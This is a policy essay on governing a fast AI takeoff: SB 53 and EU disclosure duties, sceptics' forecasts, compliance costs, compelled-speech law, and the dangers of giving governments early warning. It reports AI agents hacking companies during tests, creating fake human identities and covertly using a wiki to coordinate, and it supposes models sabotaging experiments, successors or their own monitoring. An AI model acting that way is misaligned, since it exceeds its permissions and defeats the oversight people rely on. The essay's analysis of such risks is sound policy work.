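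How quickly the public heard about other incidents in 2026 depended on who discovered them and what the discoverers chose to do. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Agents also created fake human identities during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which published its own incident report. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. The public learned of this in early September, but OpenAI seems to have known for many months, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026).

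The wiki case is probably the most worrying for disclosure. Hugging Face had security staff who might have discovered the attack without being told. Few people would notice strange activity on an old wiki, so officials would depend on the company to tell them. A takeoff would probably produce many incidents that are even harder to notice, because they would happen entirely on the company's own computers.

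### How well do companies comply?

It is hard to say how well companies comply with these laws, partly because California is still working out what compliance involves. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on carrying out SB 53, which Scott Singer wrote with twelve co-authors, lists basic choices that the state faces:

- which companies the policies should cover
- how detailed a company's framework should be
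- how officials should sort the incident reports that need urgent attention from the rest

Whether SB 53 produces better plans will depend largely on what California accepts. If the state accepts a vague framework in the first year, other companies will have little reason to write a precise one. Singer et al. conclude that the law is an important first step but that the state will need stronger outside evaluation, fuller reports of serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement.

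The report's contributors know the field well. One has since joined the California office that receives companies' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI. The state has gained some of the expertise it needs to read those companies' reports, but it has to compete for such people with the companies it oversees.

METR's reviews are useful evidence about the quality of company reports. They don't show whether Anthropic obeyed the law, because METR was checking whether the company's evidence supported its conclusions, and a weak report can still be lawful. In Europe, the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after their incidents were insufficient, which suggests that voluntary disclosure fell short there too.

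SB 53 also lets a company stay in compliance by rewriting its thresholds, as long as it publishes the change and explains it. The August report included new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to cause harm. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. There may be good technical reasons for the change, since almost any knowledgeable assistant could help somewhat, but its models might have crossed the old threshold.

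### Would the duties last through a takeoff?

The AI Office enforces Europe's rules mainly through fines and control over access to the European market, which work only while companies want to do business there. The AI Futures blog expects both tools to become less effective as companies approach AGI. The best models will be expensive to run and only slightly better at everyday tasks, so companies will gain less by selling them than by using the same chips for automated research. Companies would then release fewer of their best models in Europe, and the AI Office would receive fewer model reports.

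The maximum fine would shrink in the same period, because it is 3 percent of turnover. Suppose a company with a turnover of €50 billion moves most of its chips from serving customers to research, and its turnover falls to €10 billion. The maximum fine would fall from €1.5 billion to €300 million while the company's models become more dangerous. A company that expects to build superintelligence within a year might consider €300 million a minor cost.

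The company might also refuse to pay, perhaps by claiming that national security exempts it. As a last resort, it could leave Europe. The AI Futures blog estimates that the EU has less than 7 percent of the world's AI computing power, so AGI companies could manage without European data centres. They rely more on European researchers but would need them less once AI could do the research.

The blog answers its own argument by saying that much of the preparation would last even if Europe could no longer enforce the rules. A company has no reason to throw away its threat models or remove its security measures. If a company becomes alarmed by its models, it will probably turn to the safety staff it hired to meet the rules. It may also keep working with outside evaluators, or bring them in-house if security becomes too tight for outside access. If the US government urgently needs a company's forecasts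 or security plans, the company will already have written them for the AI Office.

Documents can go out of date quickly, though, and staff may have no power to act on them. A threat model written for systems that assist researchers might be of little use for systems that run research by themselves. A safety team also needs computing power and the attention of senior managers, and a company under commercial pressure could take away both without dismissing the team.

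### Stronger models that companies kept back

Companies' behaviour in 2026 gives an early test of both arguments. In its August report, Anthropic described "Model 2", an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the company's most powerful released model at the time (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development overall. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI both revealed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

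These cases support part of the AI Futures blog's prediction. The companies had stronger models than the ones they sold, and the European Code did not require model reports for models that stayed unreleased. When the companies found the cryptographic weaknesses, they went to the US government first. That fits the blog's view that only companies' home governments will have much power over them late in a takeoff.

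However, the companies were still selling their best work. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, the day before it declared that its automated-research threshold had been met. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it strong reasons to care about revenue and to avoid misleading investors. Some of its most specific statements about the acceleration appeared in its stock-market filing. For now, commercial pressure gives regulators some leverage, and Europe has probably not yet lost most of its leverage.

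The public learned about Model 2 because Anthropic's own policy covers unreleased models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes how the company reviews models before using them internally and monitors that use. This is the kind of planning the duties are meant to encourage, but the European rules are not the only reason for it, because Anthropic had a safety framework long before the Code existed.

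The record supports the argument that documents will remain useful. METR's figure of 1.97 came from a private report that Anthropic had already written. Officials with the right to request that report could have had the figure in August, without waiting for an 11-week investigation. Safety staff and work with outside evaluators have also lasted so far, and METR's access increased.

Companies' promises about when to stop have not lasted as well. Anthropic withdrew its toughest commitment in February, before its models reached the automated-research threshold, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework by autumn. So during a takeoff, companies seem more likely to keep the parts of their plans that help them understand a danger than the parts that would make them give up their lead.

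California's duties might last longer than Europe's because they depend less on whether a company sells its models. The quarterly summaries also cover unreleased models, and a company with staff and offices in California can't easily avoid the state's courts. But the small fines would give a company little reason to make those summaries informative.

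## Is it too early, or too costly, to legislate for takeoff?

Some critics of planning and disclosure duties doubt that a takeoff will come soon, and others expect early rules to measure the wrong things. Opponents of regulation also worry about cost and about falling behind China. Some companies have argued in court that a state can't force them to describe the harm they might do.

### Doubts about takeoff

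Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to change society greatly, but over decades, because better methods have to become useful products, which people and organisations then have to adopt. A hospital, for example, has to test a new system, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators, however good the model is. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff scenarios and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

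In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) added that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, so governments can worry less about how fast capabilities improve. They thought this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. They also noted that a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects.

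This is a good argument against expecting a research breakthrough to transform the economy within a year. It is a weaker argument against worrying about dangers inside an AI company, because a company that uses a model for its own research has already deployed it. A misaligned model could sabotage its successor without any hospital or bank adopting it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that a self-improvement loop will probably begin within 2 to 10 years and produce models that can do what Kapoor and Narayanan assume AI can't.

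In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 10, 2026), the sceptics Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will look for early warnings of recursive self-improvement. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected every research paper the AI agents wrote. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

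Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also doubts that a takeoff is close. He debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in late November (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They disagreed mainly about whether AI could greatly speed up AI research with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data, only by learning to use them better. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to expect this, and gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years. According to Patel's summary, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance, and Kokotajlo above 50 percent, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

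That is a long wait, but Erdil once expected a longer one. In April 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu put transformative AI in 2045 or later and thought an intelligence explosion implausible, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025).

Patel changed position much faster. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's progress in mathematics, from barely solving high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in autumn 2026. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, because companies mostly want to know whether a new method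 works, and they can measure that without a deep theory of why.

Critics doubt that AI research is so easy to measure. Cindy Wu argues that most of the difficulty is in defining a measure that a model can't game. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that companies already have such measures, including how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on, and that real improvements tend to show up on many tests at once. Lambert (2026) partly agrees in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, and expects AI to surpass people within a few years at the engineering behind large experiments, but doesn't expect this to make models dramatically different in nature.

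So the disagreement is largely about whether AI that excels at well-defined tasks will also learn to choose good research directions. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled doesn't resolve this, because it covers only well-specified tasks. Estimates still vary widely. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence could overthrow the government within a year (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*).

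### What a low probability can justify

Legislators don't have to decide who is right before requiring reports, because a cheap precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a badly handled takeoff would cause a loss of $1 trillion. A reporting duty costs companies and governments $150 million over three years, and officials use the warning to prevent the loss in 1 takeoff out of 100. A forced pause costs $200 billion and prevents the loss half the time. The expected benefit of either measure is:

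probability of takeoff × chance that the measure prevents the loss × size of the loss

| Probability of takeoff within three years | Expected benefit of reporting (cost: $0.15 billion) | Expected benefit of a pause (cost: $200 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.1 billion | $5 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| 20% | $2 billion | $100 billion |
| 50% | $5 billion | $250 billion |

Reporting is worthwhile if the probability is above 1.5 percent, but the pause is worthwhile only if it is above 40 percent. Someone with Erdil's estimate and someone with Kokotajlo's would therefore disagree about the pause but agree about the reports. This is similar to their actual positions, since Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but both think the chance is high enough that society needs a plan.

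This reasoning can also go badly wrong. If the loss were $1,000 trillion instead of $1 trillion, even a one in a thousand chance of takeoff would seem to justify the pause. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such numbers, which they describe as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". Nobody can check a forecast of an unprecedented event against a record of similar ones.

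The calculation also assumes that officials learn something useful. If companies submit only a few reassuring paragraphs, the warning might prevent the loss in only 1 in 10,000 takeoffs. Using Erdil's 20 percent estimate, the expected benefit would be $20 million, far less than the cost.

A stricter test is whether a duty would be worth having even if no takeoff came. Incident reports and security requirements pass fairly easily, since attacks by AI agents and thefts of models matter anyway. Quarterly figures on automated research are harder to defend this way, because their main value would be to show who is right about takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor did, however, make reducing uncertainty one of their chief policy goals.

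These sceptics don't oppose disclosure. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against what they call extraordinary interventions. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They cite the example of encryption software, which the US government once restricted because criminals might use it. The government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but it later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

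By this standard, state reporting laws are mild. Legislatures passed them in the ordinary way, and companies can keep building and selling models while they report. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency and auditing as areas of agreement between people who see AI as a normal technology and people who don't. They also wrote an essay with members of the *AI 2027* team, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. Its recommendations include developer transparency, independent auditing and preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement, according to an AI-generated abstract. Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely, would still require companies to report serious incidents involving internal models.

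### Rules that fix the wrong tests in place

According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, critics of AI safety laws also say that the evidence is too limited to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a more careful version of this argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, using the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can control it fairly easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change.

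Amodei says Anthropic has run into this problem several times with its own safety policy. If the company fixes a list of requirements for future models, the ones that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A law is much harder to rewrite than Anthropic's policy. If a law passed in 2024 had named the hacking tests of the time, companies might still have to run them even though their best models now score near the maximum.

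Lorica discusses a current proposal with a similar weakness. It would require companies to release a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in their own research. But ordinary customers don't give a model access to a company's training systems, so their experience might reveal little about what the model would do there.

Disclosure avoids much of this problem because companies choose the tests and the law only requires them to report the results. Amodei says that is why Anthropic supported transparency laws first. Legislators could later use the evidence to write narrower rules about the risks that prove serious. Ziosi and colleagues make the same case for SB 53. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind SB 53, also recommended targeted measures that balance the technology's benefits against material risks.

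For this to work, the reports have to contain useful evidence. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* considers SB 53 a possible model for other states despite its flaws, but says the law should be judged by the value of the information it produces. It also raises concerns about routine filings and checklists. Early experience gives some reason for concern. By June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, Amodei was calling for mandatory outside testing and government power to block dangerous models. He emphasised Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, which Anthropic itself had announced.

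Legislators also need time to act on what they learn, and Amodei notes that Congress can take several years. If full automation comes around 2040, as Erdil's median suggests, legislators could study a decade of reports before writing detailed rules. If it comes in 2027 or 2028, they would have only a year or two of reports and might not finish a law in time. Disclosing first and regulating later therefore suits the sceptics' forecast better than Kokotajlo's. If automation comes that soon, disclosure would help mainly if legislators had already passed rules that a report could trigger, as Winter and Bullock suggest.

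### The cost to companies

Opponents often say that AI safety laws burden start-ups and protect large companies that can afford lawyers. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to promote regulation that damaged start-ups. Anthropic would benefit from rules that its smaller rivals found harder to follow, but the main duties under state laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

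Published estimates of what these companies spend on compliance are hard to find, so the figures here are a generous guess. If a company hired 20 people to handle its state reporting duties, at $500,000 a year each including overheads, and spent another $5 million a year on outside testing, it would spend $15 million a year in total.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
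| $500 million | 3% |
| $2 billion | 0.75% |
| $10 billion | 0.15% |

Three percent would be a real burden for a company just over the threshold, though it could probably manage with a smaller team. For the leading companies, $15 million is small next to what they spend on research. By the end of August 2026, the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers were each using more than $7,000 worth of coding agents a day, according to company figures that Patel quotes. Over 250 working days, that comes to $1.75 million per researcher, so $15 million would cover agent use for about nine of them.

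California also left some of the costliest ideas out of SB 53. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the law omits SB 1047's annual outside audits and its penalties based on the cost of computing. Illinois has since brought back yearly audits, and costs would rise further if many more states wrote their own definitions.

The staff time that reporting takes up may matter more than the money. Few people can judge whether a model might sabotage its own oversight, and a company also needs those people for safety research. If a company has 100 of them and reports take up a fifth of their time, it loses the equivalent of 20 full-time researchers. The loss would be worst during a takeoff, when incidents and updates would come most often. A larger budget wouldn't help much then, because new staff take time to find and train.

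But much of this work is useful to the company itself. A prepared company would assess its internal models and investigate incidents even without a law, so the extra burden is writing up the results for officials. Legislators can reduce that burden by asking for figures companies already record, such as how they divide their computing power. They can also let companies drop tests that are no longer informative, as SB 53 does. The European Code is less flexible because it requires every company to cover the same four risks.

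### Competition with China

President Trump gave the simplest form of the competitiveness argument when he told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (quoted in Sinha 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). On this view, anything that slows American companies helps China. Amodei agrees that the stakes are very high, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

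How much a delay matters depends on the size of the American lead. Kapoor and Narayanan think rival states can match the most advanced models within months. If the lead were four months, a four-week halt in research would use up about a quarter of it, while writing a report as research continues would use up almost none. California's law lets a company publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model. Outside testing under the European Code could delay a release by several weeks, but the company can keep developing its next model meanwhile.

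The competitiveness argument is therefore much stronger against pauses than against reports. Lorica similarly thinks coordinated slowdowns raise questions about competition but considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

Some safety duties would also help the United States keep its lead. Christiano told Patel that companies should pause work on better methods until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during a takeoff, and the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. A legal duty to meet a security standard would reduce the same danger and burden companies much less than that pause. Kokotajlo and Erdil add that the United States should stop antagonising China if it expects to need a treaty on superintelligence, advice that a government focused only on winning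 would be unlikely to take.

### Compelled speech

In the United States, a company can also argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. Courts give states more room to require facts about a product. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let a state require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement was reasonable. That description easily covers a list of ingredients, but it may not cover a published opinion about whether an AI model might escape human control, because experts disagree and the company might reject the premise.

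NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, and Elon Musk's X have both won compelled-speech cases against California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld a block on a rule requiring online businesses to assess and report the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court sided with X against a law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In December 2025, Musk's AI company, xAI, made a compelled-speech argument against a California law on training data disclosure.

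A state defending SB 53 could distinguish the two 2024 cases. Both were about how companies treat lawful speech, and the judges in *NetChoice* objected that California was in effect recruiting businesses to censor it. SB 53 concerns product safety, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or has disabled its own monitoring. It also lets companies choose their own thresholds and describe the risks in their own words. The hardest part to defend is probably the requirement to publish a summary of catastrophic risk assessments, because it makes a company give its judgement on a disputed question.

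Reports made only to officials are easier to defend because the company doesn't have to give the public a message it disagrees with, but they still raise a constitutional problem. The reports in *NetChoice* were confidential, and the court still held that the First Amendment applied. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep the names private. The justices found that California rarely used the lists to start investigations and had not seriously considered less intrusive ways to get the information.

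To survive a similar challenge, a reporting law should ask for facts, limit them to what officials need and explain how officials will use them. ARI's proposal that companies report the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work fits these conditions well, because the share is a checkable fact and the company doesn't have to say whether it is dangerous. A requirement that companies estimate their own catastrophic risk would be easier to challenge in court, whether the estimates went to officials or the public.

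## Could giving governments this knowledge make matters worse?

Some people who take the danger of a takeoff seriously worry about what a government would do with early warning of one. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025), a former Defense Department official, recalled that many people in the field once thought it dangerous even to discuss AGI with Washington. They called such talk an "info hazard" because they feared that officials who understood AGI might speed up the risks. Beall thinks their silence left Washington unprepared.

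### Leaks

A company's report to the government could help thieves or rivals if a spy, hacker or careless official leaked it. A rival that learned how the company had sped up its research could copy the method, and the company would lose lead time it might have used for safety work. A thief who learned where the company's security was weak could steal the model.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can read a report. Suppose each reader has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 percent with 10 readers (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 63 percent with 100. Some readers are more careful than others, but every extra office that receives a report adds some risk.

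Governments sometimes expose confidential records. California accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential donor forms on a public website, as came out in the 2021 Supreme Court case about charity donors. No similar leak of an AI company's report seems to be publicly known, though the reporting duties are new. Winter and Bullock think state governments generally lack the capacity to handle detailed reports securely, and would have companies send them to the federal government instead.

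Thieves would usually do better to attack the company, which has the model, the code and the staff who wrote it. A rival that learned how much of a company's research AI does would know that it was behind, but not how to catch up. The AI 2040 plan's high leak estimates are for sharing the research methods themselves. Companies also seem to consider the risk manageable. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures. According to Winter and Bullock, the companies did not object to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes and stressed that the information should be handled securely.

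The risk of leaks is a good reason to keep training methods out of routine reports, but a weak reason to have no reports. Information about security weaknesses needs more careful handling, so officials could inspect it at the company and take away only a security rating.

### Racing

Officials who learn how capable the models are might conclude that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world. They could then give the leading company more chips, remove rules that slow it down and discourage it from pausing. China might notice and speed up its own work, or try to stop the American project by force. Beall warns that countries expecting a permanent disadvantage could be tempted to bomb data centres, assassinate researchers or start a war over Taiwan.

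Marsh thinks a race led by the US government would be hard to end safely. The United States could use AI it still controlled to impose its will on China, or it could hand power to AI it might not control. China could anticipate either outcome and escalate first. The two countries could still make a deal later, but with more at stake and worse information.

However, the government doesn't need confidential reports to start racing. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. When officials learned about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in 2026, they considered reviewing models before release, and later restricted access to its successors. In that case, knowing about a powerful model made them more cautious, but they were reacting to the danger of misuse rather than a chance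 to win a race.

The kind of information officials get probably matters as much as the amount. A report that a model does the work of a thousand researchers, with nothing about whether it is safe, gives officials a reason to want more of it built. If the report also includes the fact that the model sabotaged two experiments, they have a reason to slow down. Disclosure rules should therefore require evidence about safety and capabilities together.

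Keeping the government uninformed might not reassure China either. Marsh thinks the risk of war would be at most slightly lower if companies raced without much government involvement. China's spies could discover a fast takeoff at an American company even if Washington didn't know about it, and Washington would then be unable to negotiate. Marsh suggests starting with a modest agreement in which both countries share information about their AI progress and let each other check large data centres. A disclosure law passed by one country could hardly create this exchange on its own.

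### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A president who knew which company was ahead could also use that knowledge to take control of its models or punish it for refusing an order. The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department is the best evidence of how far an American government might go.

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted the right to use AI for anything lawful. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives most of the chronology.

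| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| February 27 and March 3 | President Trump and Hegseth label Anthropic a supply chain risk, tell all federal agencies to stop using its products, and ban defence contractors from doing business with it |
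| August 27 | A federal judge in California sets aside one of the two legal designations |
| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The department argued that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards or weights and might stop it from working when the military needed it. It also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

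The California court ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The Washington judges, however, applied a broader 2018 law and found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. They also found that a supplier can be a supply chain risk even if its motives are good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was meant for suppliers who secretly sabotage their products, not for one that openly enforces its terms.

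The department had a real concern. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that the military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. But the department could have addressed that concern by buying from another supplier. Banning contractors from all business with Anthropic, even non-military business, put far more pressure on the company.

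The dispute shows how officials could misuse a safety report, although in this case the department learned of Anthropic's restrictions by negotiating a contract. On the Washington court's reading, Anthropic created a risk partly by training Claude to behave in certain ways. If American officials received the model specifications that the European AI Office gets, they could search them for refusals they disliked.

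Winter and Bullock thought the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. They also pointed out that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency, for example to make a company change a dangerous model. This makes it hard to prevent abuse simply by removing the powers.

### The FTC's demands for safety records

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. It began looking into AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each company received a 50-page demand covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On October 26, the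 FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic had warned investors about "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety. Curi thought the FTC's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the warning, but the evidence that the FTC singled Anthropic out is fairly weak. OpenAI also received a subpoena, and people at other AI companies had to testify too. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' systems, which a consumer protection agency could reasonably investigate.

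Even a fair investigation could discourage companies from reporting problems. Suppose reporting a borderline incident raises a company's chance of being investigated from 5 to 30 percent, and an investigation costs the company $50 million. Reporting then costs it an average of $12.5 million (0.25 × $50 million). California's maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million, and the company could argue that a borderline incident didn't have to be reported.

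Withholding information also carries risks for companies. The FTC's investigation came amid scrutiny of incidents that companies had not previously disclosed, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead the federal task force that is consulting AI companies about superintelligence, so a company's lawyers might worry that candid answers to the task force would reach the investigators.

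### Mistakes at the critical moment

Well-meaning officials could also do harm. They might misread an incomplete report, panic and use whatever legal power was quickest, even if it didn't fit the problem.

The export control directive of June 2026 shows how giving governments this knowledge can make matters worse. Anthropic received it on a Friday evening, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using the models, so the company had to switch both off for every customer (Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later, after a Commerce Department review (Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export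 restrictions*).

The officials may have been right that the safeguards were inadequate, but they used a rule about foreigners to address a weakness that Americans could also exploit. During a takeoff, a similar order could lock out some of the people monitoring a research model while it kept running.

Officials also need enough skill to avoid false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 100 quarterly reports cover a period of dangerous acceleration. Officials recognise 8 of the 10, but also raise the alarm over 20 percent of the other 90, which adds 18 false alarms. Only 8 of their 26 alarms, or 31 percent, are correct. If better staff cut the false alarm rate to 5 percent, the share of correct alarms rises to 64 percent. An agency that collected reports without hiring people who could interpret them might well make matters worse.

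Withholding the reports would not stop officials from intervening, because they would still hear about the most alarming incidents. Winter and Bullock expect a better-informed government to be less heavy-handed in an emergency. The June case partly supports them, since officials lifted the restrictions once they had reviewed the models. But the review came after the order, and 18 days is a long time when research is moving quickly.

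### A single government project

The most drastic thing governments could do with this knowledge is take AGI development away from companies. The former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would start its own AGI project, perhaps in 2027 or 2028, and stop private companies from competing with it. Beall would consider nationalisation as a last resort if AGI development threatened the constitutional order.

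Centralisation would end the race between American companies, and a government project could be better protected against foreign spies. Marsh mentions the first advantage but worries about concentration of power and ordinary incompetence. Marsh also doubts that an American project would solve alignment unless the people in charge prioritised it.

The government might not need to buy the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how it might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the supply of essential materials and require companies to accept contracts for national defence. If the government used the Act to claim the necessary chips, nobody else could train a leading model. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

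Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralisation is a good idea, but suggests ways to make it safer:

- **A board that can say no.** Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model or an expansion of its permissions.
- **Pauses from above and below.** Leaders and technical staff could both stop work in an emergency, and the project would need a new safety case before each stage.
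- **Early reports.** Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each large increase in training, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for pausing.
- **Protected dissent.** A worried employee could have a representative argue the case anonymously, and the process would have to resolve the disagreement, not just record it.
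- **Plans for abuse.** A separate division would prepare for the theft of a model and for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

The board is the most important of these safeguards, because the others mostly produce warnings that someone still has to act on. Its independence would depend on who appointed its members and whether the president could dismiss them. A president who wanted to use the project to gain personal power would have a strong reason to fill the board with loyalists. The safeguards would probably help more against recklessness than against a deliberate takeover.

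### Limits on what officials can do

Legislators could restrict how agencies use companies' reports. For example, the law could let the agency that receives them assess risks, prepare for emergencies and enforce safety rules with them, but not choose military suppliers or punish a company for its political views. American aviation has a similar rule. Pilots send reports of near misses to NASA, and the aviation regulator may not use those reports for enforcement unless they involve an accident or a crime. An AI law would also need an exception for imminent danger, because officials who learned of such a danger would have to act.

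Such limits would not have protected Anthropic from the Pentagon, which didn't rely on safety reports. A narrower definition of a supply chain risk, close to Henderson's reading, would have protected it better. Anthropic argued in a petition, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the broad reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to rehear the case.

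Courts can make officials explain themselves. The government had to give the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California its records of why it acted against Anthropic, and the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls them "slim". Government lawyers accepted in court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

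But the California court took nearly six months to decide the main case. The Washington court also held that the need for speed allowed the department to exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections afterwards. Companies would need this protection most during a takeoff, but it could be weakest then because a takeoff would almost always seem urgent.

Congress could act as a second check if it received the same reports as the executive. Many of its members stay in office when a president leaves. The joint select committee that Marsh proposes could handle the reports. Legislators could also require that the most urgent warnings reach the president and senior members of both parties at the same time, so that no single official could hide them. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a precedent in the CRITIC system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for a warning to reach the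 White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Publication would let outsiders check officials' claims. A president who called one company uniquely dangerous would be easier to contradict if every company's incident record were public. The government could also publish how often each agency used confidential reports and for what purpose, which would reveal little to China. But letting more people read the confidential reports makes leaks more likely, even as it makes abuse harder. A reasonable compromise is to give several branches of government the evidence about risks and safety, but not the training methods.

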